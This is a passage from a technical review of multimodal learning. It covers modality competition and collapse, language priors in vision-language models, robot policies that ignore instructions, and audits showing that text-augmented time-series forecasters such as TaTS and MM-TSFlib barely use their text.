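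Joint training can also produce worse encoders for the individual modalities. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) classified items for sale from a picture and a text, and the text-only network beat the joint one. They then kept the jointly trained encoders fixed and tested each on its own modality. Each had a higher error than a network trained on its modality alone. The picture encoder's accuracy fell to zero for some classes, such as "fabric" and "business".

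### Where the inputs meet

Designers have to choose the point at which a network combines its modalities. In early fusion, the inputs $x_A$ and $x_B$ enter the same first layer. In late fusion, each passes through its own encoder $\varphi$, and only a small classifier $c$ at the end receives both:

$$f_{\text{early}}=g(x_A,x_B),\qquad f_{\text{late}}=c\big(\varphi_A(x_A),\,\varphi_B(x_B)\big).$$

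Intermediate fusion combines the modalities at a stage between early and late fusion. Late fusion is convenient because each encoder can be designed for its modality, but each modality then affects the training of the other's encoder only through their shared error. If one encoder already predicts the target, the other receives little gradient.

On Kinetics, merging frames and sound halfway through the network raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over late fusion, to just above the frames-only score. That network also had 37% fewer parameters, so it may have done better because it overfitted less.

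### Competition from a random start

Huang and colleagues prove that joint training can leave a useful modality unlearned. In their artificial data, each of $K$ classes has one characteristic feature in each modality. Both features are clear in most examples, but in a small share $\mu_r$ the feature in modality $r$ is too faint to identify the class. The network uses late fusion, with one layer of neurons per encoder, and minimises cross-entropy.

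For each class and modality, let $\Gamma$ measure how closely the best-placed neuron matches the class's feature. The neurons have a smoothed ReLU activation that behaves like $x^q$ near zero, with $q\ge 3$. Early in training, $\Gamma$ therefore grows approximately as

$$\Gamma^{(t+1)}=\Gamma^{(t)}+\eta A\,\big(\Gamma^{(t)}\big)^{q-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ reflects the strength of the feature. Growth of this kind magnifies small leads. Take $q=3$ and two equally strong modalities whose values of $\Gamma$ start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

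Once the network can classify the examples from the winning modality, those examples contribute less to the gradient, and the losing modality stays near its starting level until training has almost converged. This second phase resembles gradient starvation, but here the random starting weights help determine which feature is starved. A stronger feature is more likely to win, but Huang and colleagues show that the weaker modality keeps some chance of winning each class, however large the difference in strength. One network can therefore learn some classes from pictures and others from text.

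If modality $r$ wins a share $p_r$ of the classes, the joint network's test error is about

$$p_1\mu_1+p_2\mu_2 ,$$

a weighted average of the errors that the two single-modality networks would make. Suppose that the first modality is unclear in 5% of examples and the second in 20%, and that the first wins 70% of the classes. The joint network then has an error of 9.5%, compared with 5% for the better modality alone. A network that had learned both would fail only when both were unclear, which is 1% of the time if the two are independent.

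The theorem explains how adding an input can do harm, but it covers only networks whose encoders have a single layer and start from random weights, and whose output weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude networks with pretrained encoders, which are now the usual kind.

### The modality that is quickest to learn

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a network given several modalities comes to rely on the one it learns fastest and then stops learning to use the others. They call this the greedy-learner hypothesis.

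Their networks use intermediate fusion. Each modality has its own branch with its own prediction, and fusion modules pass information between the branches at several layers. To measure how much a branch depends on the other modality, Wu and colleagues replace the information that arrives from the other branch with its average over the training set. If the branch for modality $m_0$ has accuracy $A(f_0)$ before this change and $A(f_0')$ after it, the conditional utilisation rate of $m_1$ given $m_0$ is

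$$u(m_1\mid m_0)=\frac{A(f_0)-A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}.$$

For one network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth. The colour branch thus lost 63% of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour. Despite its name, the rate does not measure conditional information. The rate for colour given depth would also be close to zero if colour had nothing to add to depth.

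As a control for chance, Wu and colleagues trained many networks on two identical copies of one modality, and the networks relied more on one copy as often as on the other. With two different modalities, the networks tended to rely more on the same one, with an average difference between the two rates of about 0.4 for gestures and 0.1 for front and rear views of 3D objects. Chance can therefore determine which of two equal inputs a network relies on more, as the theorem of Huang and colleagues would suggest, but differences between modalities make one outcome more likely.

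The evidence that speed is the cause is weaker. Wu and colleagues measure speed by adding up the squared gradients of the weights that carry each modality's information, relative to the squared size of those weights. The imbalances in speed resemble those in utilisation. But both measurements come from the same joint training, so a network that relies on a modality for some other reason might also update that modality's weights more. A better test would be to measure how quickly separate networks learn each modality, as Marty and colleagues did for colour and shape in handwritten digits.

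Wu and colleagues also gave extra updates to whichever modality was behind. On the 3D objects, this removed nearly all of the average imbalance and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.4%. On gestures, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.2%, which is less than the variation between runs. In both cases, the ordinary joint network had already beaten the best single-modality network, so an unbalanced network isn't necessarily worse than one with a single input.

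Accuracy dropped much more on pairs of grey and coloured digits, where a network trained on both pictures reached 45% and one trained on only the grey pictures reached 99%. This drop comes from a shortcut rather than crowding out, because the colour matched the digit in training but hardly did in the test.

### How long one modality learns alone

In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023) calculate how long a network uses only one modality. This unimodal phase is one of the plateaus described earlier for two-layer linear networks, in which a feature's total weight grows at a rate set by its covariance with the target.

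Take two single-number modalities and late fusion, and let $\lambda_A>\lambda_B$ be their covariances with the target. If both total weights start at a small value $\theta_0$, the network learns $A$ at about time $t_A=\ln(1/\theta_0)/\lambda_A$. By then, the weight on $B$ has covered only a fraction $\lambda_B/\lambda_A$ of its growth on a logarithmic scale. It covers the rest at a new rate $\lambda_{B\mid A}$, the covariance of $B$ with the residual that $A$ leaves. The ratio of the two learning times is therefore

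$$\frac{t_B}{t_A}=1+\frac{\lambda_A-\lambda_B}{\lambda_{B\mid A}} .$$

For modalities with many dimensions, the formula has the same form, with matrix norms in place of the covariances.

Correlation between the inputs can prolong the phase because $A$ then accounts for part of $B$'s contribution. Suppose the target is $x_A+x_B$, where $x_A$ has a standard deviation of 2 and $x_B$ of 1. Without correlation, the network takes 4 times as long to learn $B$ as to learn $A$. With a correlation of 0.5 it takes 5 times as long, and with 0.9 almost 17 times. But correlation can also reduce the ratio of the learning times. If both inputs had a standard deviation of 1 and their best weights were 2 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 would lower it from 2 to 1.67.

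The network may also learn the less useful modality first. For uncorrelated inputs with best weights $w$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the order depends on $w\sigma^2$, while the squared error that an input removes is $w^2\sigma^2$. Suppose $A$ has weight 1 and standard deviation 3, and $B$ has weight 4 and standard deviation 1. The network learns $A$ first because its $w\sigma^2$ is 9 and that of $B$ is 4, although $A$ removes 9 units of squared error and $B$ removes 16. It then takes 2.25 times as long to learn $B$. If training stopped on the plateau before then, the network would have learned only the less useful input. Standardising the inputs would reverse the order here.

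Fusing the inputs later makes the phase longer. In a two-layer network with early fusion, both modalities share the output weight. Once $A$ has made that weight large, $B$ can use it immediately, so there is no separate plateau. With late fusion, every weight on the path from $B$ has to grow from its small starting value. In deeper networks, the layers after the fusion point are shared in the same way. If a network has $L$ layers, merges the modalities after layer $F$ with $F\ge 3$, and starts with weights of size $\epsilon$, then for small $\epsilon$

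$$\frac{t_B}{t_A}-1\;\propto\;\epsilon^{\,L-F}.$$

With starting weights of 0.1, merging one layer earlier makes the phase roughly ten times shorter relative to $t_A$. But Zhang, Latham and Saxe describe a nonlinear task, involving an XOR rule within one modality, that an early-fusion network fails to learn.

In these linear networks, the phase ends if $B$ adds any predictive information and the data are plentiful. But when a network has more weights than its data can determine, a long phase can make the neglect of $B$ permanent. The network may use $A$ to fit every training target, including the noise, before it learns $B$. The residual is then zero, so the weights on $B$ receive no gradient.

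### What decides the winner

The three accounts differ mainly in their assumptions about early growth. Zhang, Latham and Saxe assume linear networks with very small starting weights, where the covariances determine which input dominates, so retraining from a new random start should give the same result. Huang and colleagues assume faster-than-exponential growth, so a chance advantage can determine which input dominates. Wu and colleagues base their proposed pattern on experiments and don't derive it from a particular model. Covariances alone can't easily explain their control with identical copies, which have equal covariances, and the preference shared by networks with different modalities is hard to attribute to chance alone.

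The accounts also disagree about whether the weaker modality recovers. In the linear theory with squared loss, the network learns it late, whereas in the theorem of Huang and colleagues it stays unlearned until training has nearly converged. This matches the earlier contrast between squared loss, whose gradient persists while any error remains, and cross-entropy, whose gradient fades once the network is confident in the correct answers. None of the three accounts fully explains the overfitting on Kinetics. A suppressed modality can still cause overfitting if the network uses it to memorise the examples that the dominant modality gets wrong.

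### Neurons that carry two modalities

In modality collapse, one modality stops contributing to a model's prediction. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the layers that combine the modalities. A neuron in these layers may respond both to a useful feature of one modality and to noise from another. Reducing the neuron's weight to suppress the noise would also weaken the useful feature, so training keeps both. The noise then masks the useful features of the modality it came from, and that modality collapses.

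They argue that such shared neurons become more common as one adds modalities. With $m$ modalities whose encoders have output sizes $d_i$, they give a lower bound on the probability that a neuron is shared:

$$p\;\ge\; m(m-1)\,\frac{d_{\min}^2}{\big(\sum_i d_i\big)^2}.$$

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this as quadratic growth, but if all encoders have the same output size, the bound simplifies to $1-1/m$, which rises from 50% with two modalities to 80% with five and then levels off. They suggest that the network doesn't give each feature its own neurons because of a form of simplicity bias, in which gradient updates increasingly fall within a few directions that the features have to share.

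The mathematical argument is better read as a proposed mechanism than as a proof. The central theorem concerns pairs of features that cancel each other out even though at least one of them is predictive. As written, the definition requires their mutual information with the target to add up to zero. Mutual information is never negative, so neither feature could be predictive.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that their experiments on hospital records and on paired pictures and sounds of digits support the mechanism. They also find that training the collapsed modality's encoder to imitate the surviving one prevents collapse. They attribute this to freeing separate directions for the noise. But such training would also give that encoder a head start, so its success doesn't rule out the explanations based on learning speed.

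In this account, unlike those, the weak modality is suppressed because it is noisy. If this is right, cleaner input should help even when the network learns that modality no faster.

### Answering from the question alone

Visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture, provided an early example of one kind of input replacing another. If the answer to most training questions about the colour of bananas is "yellow", a network can answer them without using the picture. Wu and colleagues cite studies from 2016 onwards in which networks relied on such regularities between questions and answers instead of the picture.

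Current vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much their performance depends on images by removing the images from six widely used benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The share for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and was highest on medical ones.

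These percentages overstate how much the models know from the text, because they include lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 31% of that accuracy by guessing at random. The test also measures only what a model can do without the image, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the image to label which answers seem to rest on the text, but treats this label only as a proxy. A model may have used the image and reached the same answer it would have guessed without it.

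The models also described images that did not exist. Asadi and colleagues wrote questions in 20 categories about images they never supplied, and the models gave confident visual details in more than 60% of answers on average. When given instructions like those evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When Gemini-3-Pro had to diagnose from missing medical images, it named diseases far more often than normal findings. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found similar rates in a larger test, where 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57% to 75% of cases.

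Images improve models' accuracy much more in some domains than in others, which an average does not show. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports gains from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. Where the gain is small, a model that ignores the image has almost the lowest possible loss, so more data from the same source would hardly change its behaviour.

### A language prior or joint training

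A language prior is a language model's expectation about the answer before it receives the picture. The prior can produce the same behaviour as modality competition, but the two have different origins. Asadi and colleagues call the answers about missing images a "side-effect of joint image-text training". One of their own experiments shows that a model can do well on an image benchmark without any such training. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average.

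This model had no image encoder to suppress, so its success must come from its language prior and from cues in the wording of the questions. Joint training could have contributed differently to the answers about images that never existed. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training data never contain absent or mismatched images, so a model has no chance to learn to notice when an image is missing. But competition between modalities can't directly cause an answer when one modality is absent.

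Both causes may contribute when a model neglects an image that is present. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, citing earlier work, argues that the text pathway starts near its optimum and so leaves the visual pathway with little gradient. This is a form of gradient starvation. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from the question alone, the example's gradient weight is only 0.1, compared with 0.75 if that probability is 0.25. The text prior thus removes most of the training signal from questions the model can answer from text alone, but leaves it largely intact for questions that require the image. A model should still learn to use images if its training data contain enough questions that require them.

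Joint training better explains the failures on Kinetics and on items for sale, because networks of the same kind did better on one modality alone. A similar comparison would help explain failures in vision-language models. If a simple classifier on the image encoder's output answered questions that the whole model got wrong, the model would have failed to use information it had extracted.

### When the image overrules the text

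Models pretrained on text can still rely more on images than on text. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-PvP*, tested five models that accept images, sound and text by giving them three contradictory inputs, such as a picture of one animal, the sound of another and a sentence naming a third. The question did not indicate which input to trust. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test condition, answers that followed the image were the most common, often at more than 60%. Answers that followed the sound were usually below 10%.

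This doesn't contradict the tests with missing images. The text in *Tri-PvP* is a statement that competes with the picture, whereas a language prior is the model's tendency to favor certain answers given the question. A model can therefore favor the picture over a competing statement and still describe a picture when none is provided.

In some conditions, Piao and colleagues also replaced the photograph with a picture of a written sentence, and the recorded sound with a spoken sentence. When the sound was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 49.7% of cases if the image was a photograph but in only 12.7% if it was written text. Using speech as the sound had the opposite effect. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the sound in 0.9% of cases with the original recorded sound and 25.4% with speech. Piao and colleagues suggest that this reflects how developers pretrain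 the encoders, since image encoders learn to recognise what pictures show and sound encoders often learn to transcribe speech. They did not test this by changing the pretraining. If they are right, a modality's strength depends partly on what its encoder learned before joint training.

### Robots that ignore instructions

In some robot policies, the image suppresses the text almost completely. A vision-language-action model receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. *LangForce* (2026) describes one such model, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that learned to control a robot without ever receiving the instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. The training and test scenes were very similar, and the scene nearly always revealed the task.

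Given the scene, the instruction adds little information about the right movement, so a model can ignore it and do almost as well on these tasks. This can happen without any competition between the inputs during training, and a language prior can't explain it, since language is the input the model ignores. The scene becomes a shortcut when someone asks for a different task in the same scene.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested this in simulation and on real robots. The scene stayed the same, but the instruction named a different object that was also in view. All the policies still mostly approached and picked up the original object. They were sensitive to language, since changing the instruction affected both their success and the movements that could be read from their intermediate layers, but the words of the instruction contributed little to the final choice of action. A better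 language encoder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The policies need training scenes in which the same view requires different actions depending on the instruction, like the traffic scenes that Zhou and colleagues expanded with several destinations for each history.

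## Forecasts from numbers and text

A written report can reveal a change before it appears in the numbers. A health bulletin may announce an outbreak before case counts rise, and a central bank may announce a new policy before prices respond. Researchers have therefore built forecasting models that use text along with a series' past values. The past values are usually the dominant signal, and the text is a weak one that could be decisive in some cases.

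Most of these systems combine a numerical forecasting network (the backbone) with a language model that turns the text into a list of numbers (an embedding). Others put the series and the text into a prompt and have a large language model write the forecast.

### When text helped

*Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared both designs with numbers-only forecasters on 14 datasets. On squared error, a numbers-only model did best or tied for best on six datasets, a backbone with text embeddings did best on six, and a prompted language model did best on two. If anything, the setup favoured text, because it included ten models with text and three without. The prompted models dated from 2024 and were much weaker than current ones, so their results may no longer hold.

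The effect of text varied widely even for a single backbone. With Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, adding text lowered the squared error by 17% to 19% on three datasets, but raised it by 35% on weather data and multiplied it by 2.5 on economic data. Over all 14 datasets, the difference was not statistically significant.

Text helped more when the backbone was weak, when there was more training data, and when the text contained information that the series didn't. The method of combining text and numbers also mattered, but the best one differed between datasets. A more capable language model improved forecasts made by prompting, but the size of the text model made little difference when a separate backbone handled the numbers.

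To test the role of new information, Zhang and colleagues created artificial series in which the trend, cycle or spikes changed, and paired each with a text describing the change. In one version, the change came exactly where the forecast began, so its direction could be learned only from the text. In the other, the change came earlier and was visible in the history, so the text was redundant. The table gives the mean squared errors.

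| What changes | New information: numbers only | New information: with text | Redundant text: numbers only | Redundant text: with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 | 0.477 | 0.449 | 0.428 |
| Cycle | 0.299 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.851 | 3.267 | 5.798 | 5.714 |

A network can therefore learn to use text, at least when the text is as direct as "decreasing trend". Zhang and colleagues also replaced the texts of seven real datasets with statements derived from the future values. The error rose as these statements became less explicit and was highest when the text described only the past.

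The benefit to weak backbones is harder to interpret. A weak backbone leaves more error, which could be removed by the text or by anything else the system adds along with it.

### Replacing the text

Many papers report gains from text on Time-MMD, a benchmark published in 2024. It pairs time series from nine domains, including agriculture, health and traffic, with reports and web search results from the same dates. The usual evidence is that a system's error is lower with its text branch on than with it switched off. This shows that the branch helps, but a branch that gave the same output for every text could also lower the error.

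*Semantics or Structure?* therefore kept the text branch on and replaced the text, a form of the shuffling test described earlier. It tested three systems, all with frozen text encoders. TaTS gives the text embeddings to the backbone as extra input series, and MM-TSFlib adds the text's contribution to the backbone's forecast. Aurora is a pretrained forecaster that uses attention to bring text into its numerical layers. The test covered all nine domains, four forecast lengths and three random seeds, with eight backbones each for TaTS and MM-TSFlib.

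The five replacements were an empty text, one fixed sentence for every date, texts shuffled within a domain, texts from another domain, and a list of the true future values. The table shows how much each changed the mean squared error.

| Text branch receives | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Fixed sentence | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Shuffled texts | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
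| Texts from another domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| True future values | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Branch switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.55% |

TaTS and MM-TSFlib were trained separately on each version of the text, because the replacements also applied to their training data. Their results therefore show that training on the real texts was no better than training on unrelated ones. Aurora needed no further training, so its results show how much an already trained model relied on the text.

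These averages mostly reflect one domain, Security, whose errors are so much larger than the others that they account for about 95% of the mean. Even within separate domains, there is little sign that the wording matters. Nearly all the changes for TaTS were zero when rounded to two decimal places. MM-TSFlib's error changed more, but in both directions. On economic data, where the errors are very small, one backbone did 10.8% worse with empty texts and another did 12.8% better with texts from a different domain.

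The zeros for TaTS are surprising, since retraining a network on different inputs normally changes its error at least slightly. They suggest that the text hardly reached the forecast. Some backbones make this unavoidable. DLinear, for example, forecasts each series only from its own past, so text supplied as extra series can't affect the target's forecast. The released TaTS code also blocked the gradient to the layer that adapts the text embeddings, so that layer kept its random starting weights. The audit fixed this bug before running its tests, and the text still made no difference.

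On these data, Aurora's error was the same with its text branch on and off. The branch had received gradients, but it spread its attention almost evenly over the ten summary vectors it made from each text. Switching the branch off changed the forecasts by a mean squared difference of 0.041. The difference was 0.035 in the condition without text, so most of the change was probably noise from Aurora's random sampling.

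### A column of numbers beside the text

Switching off the text branch did raise the error of MM-TSFlib and TaTS. *Semantics or Structure?* traces these gains to a column of numbers that comes with Time-MMD's texts. For each date, the column contains a language model's forecast of the target from the target's own past, which is usually close to a running average. If $f$ is the backbone, $g$ the contribution of the text and $p$ the column, the two systems compute

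$$\hat y_{\text{TaTS}}=(1-w)\,f(x,\text{text})+w\,p,\qquad \hat y_{\text{MM-TSFlib}}=(1-w)\,f(x)+w\,\big(g(\text{text})+p\big),$$

where $w$ is 0.5 for TaTS and 0.1 for MM-TSFlib. Switching off the text sets $w$ to zero, which removes the column as well. The published gains therefore combine the effects of the text and the column. Averaging a network's forecast with a running mean can lower its error without any text, for the same reason that averaging forecasts with and without weak inputs can.

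When the audit set the column to zero and left the texts in place, MM-TSFlib's error rose by 1.52%. Switching off both raised it by 1.87%, and the difference between the two increases was within the margin of error. For TaTS, setting the column to zero raised the error by 20.2%, but this figure exaggerates the column's contribution because the backbone's forecast still had only half the weight.

The same problem affects MM-TSFlib to a smaller degree, since its backbone's forecast had a weight of only 0.9. The results also vary by backbone. With iTransformer, setting the column to zero raised the error by 3.80%, more than switching off both the column and the text (1.45%). With Autoformer, setting the column to zero raised the error by only 0.05%, compared with 3.76% for switching off both. The column is the most plausible source of the average gain, but it doesn't explain the result for every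 backbone. A cleaner test would leave out the column, give the backbone's forecast its full weight, and keep the text branch on.

### Text collapse

*Does Text Actually Help?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that TaTS and MM-TSFlib ignore the content of their texts. It calls this text collapse, meaning the text branch gives nearly the same output whatever text it receives.

Their main measure is effective rank. They collect the text branch's outputs for all test examples in a matrix, subtract the average output, and compute the singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction. The effective rank is

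$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The measure equals 1 if the outputs vary in only one direction and equals the number of directions if they vary equally in all of them. Averaged over Time-MMD's domains with the PatchTST backbone, it was 1.12 for MM-TSFlib and 1.28 for TaTS. A value of 1.12 would result, for example, if one direction accounted for 97.6% of the total and a second accounted for the rest.

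A low effective rank does not prove collapse. The calculation subtracts the average output and ignores the overall size of the variation, so it can't show whether the outputs are nearly identical. A text branch that only sorted reports into good and bad news would have an effective rank of 1, but its output would still depend on the text and could be useful.

When MM-TSFlib was trained on the Environment data with an iTransformer backbone, the text branch's gradient fell to about 1% of the numerical branch's within 500 steps and did not recover. Nguyen and colleagues found similar declines in the other domains. Some of this imbalance may come from MM-TSFlib's design, which by default multiplies the text's contribution by only 0.1.

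Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to autocorrelation. They argue that the history predicts the future so well that the numerical branch receives most of the gradient. But these systems minimise squared error. As explained earlier, under squared error one input reduces another's gradient only to the extent that the two contain the same information, unless the network already fits the training targets exactly. We would therefore also expect the text's gradient to vanish if the text added little information to the history.

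The effective rank stayed close to 1 when the model was trained with OGM-GE, a method that weakens the gradients of the dominant modality. The paper describes the text branch as "redundant" rather than "lazy", because the ordinary objective gives it no task of its own.

### Training the text branch on the residual

REST-TS, the system that Nguyen and colleagues propose, gives the text branch such a task by training it to predict parts of the residual, the error that remains after a forecast from numbers alone. Other methods use residuals in similar ways. Each training step in REST-TS works as follows.

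1. The backbone turns the history into an internal representation. A fixed GPT-2 language model and a trainable layer do the same for the text. REST-TS adds the two representations and computes the joint forecast from the sum.
2. A second copy of the backbone makes a forecast without the text. Gradients do not change this copy. Instead, each of its weights moves 1% of the way towards the corresponding weight in the main backbone after every step.
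3. Subtracting the copy's forecast from the true values gives the residual. A moving average of the residual is its trend. REST-TS then removes the two components with the highest frequencies as noise and calls the rest the event part.
4. Two small networks predict the trend and event parts from the text representation alone.

The loss combines the errors of all three predictions:

$$\mathcal L=\text{MSE}_{\text{joint}}+0.1\,\text{MSE}_{\text{trend}}+0.1\,\text{MSE}_{\text{event}}.$$

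The copy changes slowly so that the residual doesn't shrink too quickly as the main backbone improves. After training, REST-TS uses only the joint forecast and discards the two small networks.

If the residual has a nonzero average, the text branch can reduce the last two losses without reading the text, by always predicting that average. It can also reduce them on the training data by memorising which residual belongs to which text. Both possibilities weaken Nguyen and colleagues' argument that the text branch has to use the text because the numerical branch cannot reduce these losses.

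In the main comparison, with four backbones and nine domains, REST-TS had a lower error than the numbers-only backbone in 35 of 36 settings. In the exception, on traffic data, its error was 0.175 and the backbone's was 0.174. REST-TS beat both TaTS and MM-TSFlib in 32 settings. Across all eight backbones in the full results, it beat the numbers-only version in 66 of 72 settings. Some gains were large, such as the drop in error from 0.552 to 0.272 with PatchTST on the Environment data.

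REST-TS also had a higher effective rank, but only 1.86 with PatchTST and 2.11 with iTransformer. On two collections of time series, including share prices, that were paired with news, REST-TS usually had a slightly lower error than TaTS. That comparison has no numbers-only baseline, so it doesn't show whether the news helped.

### Where the gain comes from

Nguyen and colleagues tested REST-TS without its two main components: the split of the residual into trend, noise and event, and the slowly changing copy of the backbone. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the three domains in this test (Climate, Health and Environment). The figures for the numbers-only backbone and TaTS are averages of their results in the main comparison.

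| System | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 1.141 | 1.070 |
| TaTS | 0.888 | 0.865 |
| REST-TS without either component | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| REST-TS | 0.846 | 0.842 |

The simpler version achieves 97% of REST-TS's gain over numbers alone with PatchTST and 95% with iTransformer. The remaining difference with iTransformer is uncertain because the component test lists REST-TS's error on climate data as 0.995, while the main comparison lists it as 1.022. Using 1.022 would raise REST-TS's average to 0.852. The simpler version apparently still trained the text branch on the undivided residual. The test includes no version without residual training, so it does not show how much the central idea contributes.

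TaTS achieves 86% of REST-TS's improvement over numbers alone with PatchTST and 90% with iTransformer. According to the audit, the wording of the text has no effect on TaTS's error. If that also holds for these runs, a system can get most of the improvement without using the text's content.

Text representations are also unlikely to explain REST-TS's large gain on the Environment data, where it halved PatchTST's error. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely similarities between text representations match similarities between the future values, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same structure). On this data, REST-TS scored 0.024 with PatchTST and 0.017 with iTransformer, so its text representations had very little to do with the target.

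Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the forecasts change when they remove the text, and REST-TS's changed most. But REST-TS adds the text representation directly to the numerical one, so removing even a constant representation would change the forecast. Replacing the real texts with shuffled ones would help to show whether the forecasts depend on the texts' content, but Nguyen and colleagues describe no such test.

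The REST-TS paper also doesn't mention the numeric column, and its forecast equations don't include one. But the equations in the TaTS paper omit the column too, and the released TaTS code uses it, so only the REST-TS code could confirm that REST-TS doesn't. Until someone checks for the column and runs REST-TS with shuffled texts, its low error is good evidence that the whole system forecasts well but weak evidence that it uses the reports.

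### When the text contains the answer

In *From Text to Forecasts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to test whether forecasters neglect text that is known to be useful. Every text in it contains information about the future. They took real share prices, computed statistics of the values to be forecast, and had the language model GPT-5.2 describe these statistics in natural prose. They could then label each token (a word or piece of a word) as part of the signal or as context.

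The tested forecaster uses attention to combine text and numbers. In the vast majority of examples, the average context token received more attention than the average signal token, even where the text improved the forecast. The examples where the text made the forecast worse had noticeably more context tokens. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what influences a prediction, but in a second experiment, deleting all the context tokens lowered the error, which supports the conclusion that context interferes with the forecast.

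The forecaster did better still when it received the same statistics as numbers. Li and colleagues conclude that such models struggle to turn a phrase like "significant rise" into a quantity. But some of the difference may arise because "significant rise" contains less information than "+15.3%". Training was also slower and less stable with words than with numbers.

The TESS system has a language model sort each text into a few categories before the forecaster receives it. The categories describe how the average and the volatility will change, what shape the series will take, and when the effect will occur. On Bitcoin prices, TESS had a squared error 29% lower than the best competing system's. On environmental measurements, its error was 1.8% higher than the best numbers-only model's.

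These experiments show that a forecaster can neglect a signal that is certainly in the text. In the audit, even replacing the texts with the true future values did not noticeably lower the error, which points to the same conclusion. This is weaker evidence, since text encoders split numbers into fragments and represent their size poorly. But it means the audited systems could have missed useful information in Time-MMD's texts, so their failure to benefit from the texts doesn't show that the texts contain no useful information.

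### How much Time-MMD's texts contain

Other evidence suggests that the texts contain little useful information. *Text Reinforcement for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes them as sparse and often irrelevant to the target, and adds that the history given to a forecaster frequently has no accompanying text. This conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the reports are of high quality and the data therefore cannot be a cause of collapse.

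The audit found that texts from consecutive dates have almost identical embeddings. The average cosine distance between neighbouring texts (1 minus cosine similarity, so 0 for identical embeddings) was 0.008 for GPT-2 and 0.031 for BERT, another language model. The encoders explain part of this similarity, because the averages were still only 0.044 and 0.084 after shuffling put texts from unrelated dates next to each other. The texts may therefore differ in ways that the embeddings barely reflect, but a system that relies on these embeddings can't use differences that are missing from them.

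The series are also short. *Fidel-TS* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) criticises Time-MMD for its many monthly series, which often have only a few hundred values. The Security series has 297 values, fewer than the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 embedding. With so few examples, a model may forecast better by ignoring the text, even if the text is somewhat informative.

Xu and colleagues also warn that the benchmark's makers collected the texts by web search after the fact, so some may have been written after the forecast date or describe the outcome directly. Such leaks would make the texts look more useful than they could be in practice. Xu and colleagues built their own benchmark from information with a known release time, such as weather forecasts and planned changes to a building's controls. They found that gains from text depended on the model's design and the text's relevance. *Time-IMM* (2025),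 a benchmark of irregularly timed series, reports consistent gains from text. These gains depended more on how well the text matched and predicted the target than on the kind of irregularity. However, the audit demonstrated that comparing results with and without text can't show whether a model uses the wording.

In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about the quality of the texts. They kept Time-MMD's series but replaced its descriptions of events. Language-model agents searched for relevant events, checked the facts and dates, and added missing details. Gemini-2.0-Flash, a language model from early 2025, then forecast the series using the same prompt with either the old or the new texts. The new texts lowered its mean absolute scaled error from 0.906 to 0.840, a 7.3% reduction. The original texts had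 therefore left out information that the model could use. The experiment didn't include a run without text, so it doesn't show whether the original texts helped at all.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Common designs neglect useful text, and Time-MMD's texts contain little useful information. A new design can't make those texts more informative, and better texts won't help a system like TaTS if they hardly affect its forecast.

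The texts in a benchmark can also determine which kind of forecaster scores best. On Context is Key, whose makers wrote specific, decisive texts for each task, Gemini-2.0-Flash clearly beat TimesFM-2.5, which received only the numbers. On TimesX, which Liu and colleagues built from 190 real series and real events, TimesFM-2.5 did slightly better than Gemini, although Gemini also received the texts. Also on TimesX, simple combinations of numerical forecasters and language models that used the texts could beat strong baselines.

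## Remedies that reweight examples or retrain the last layer

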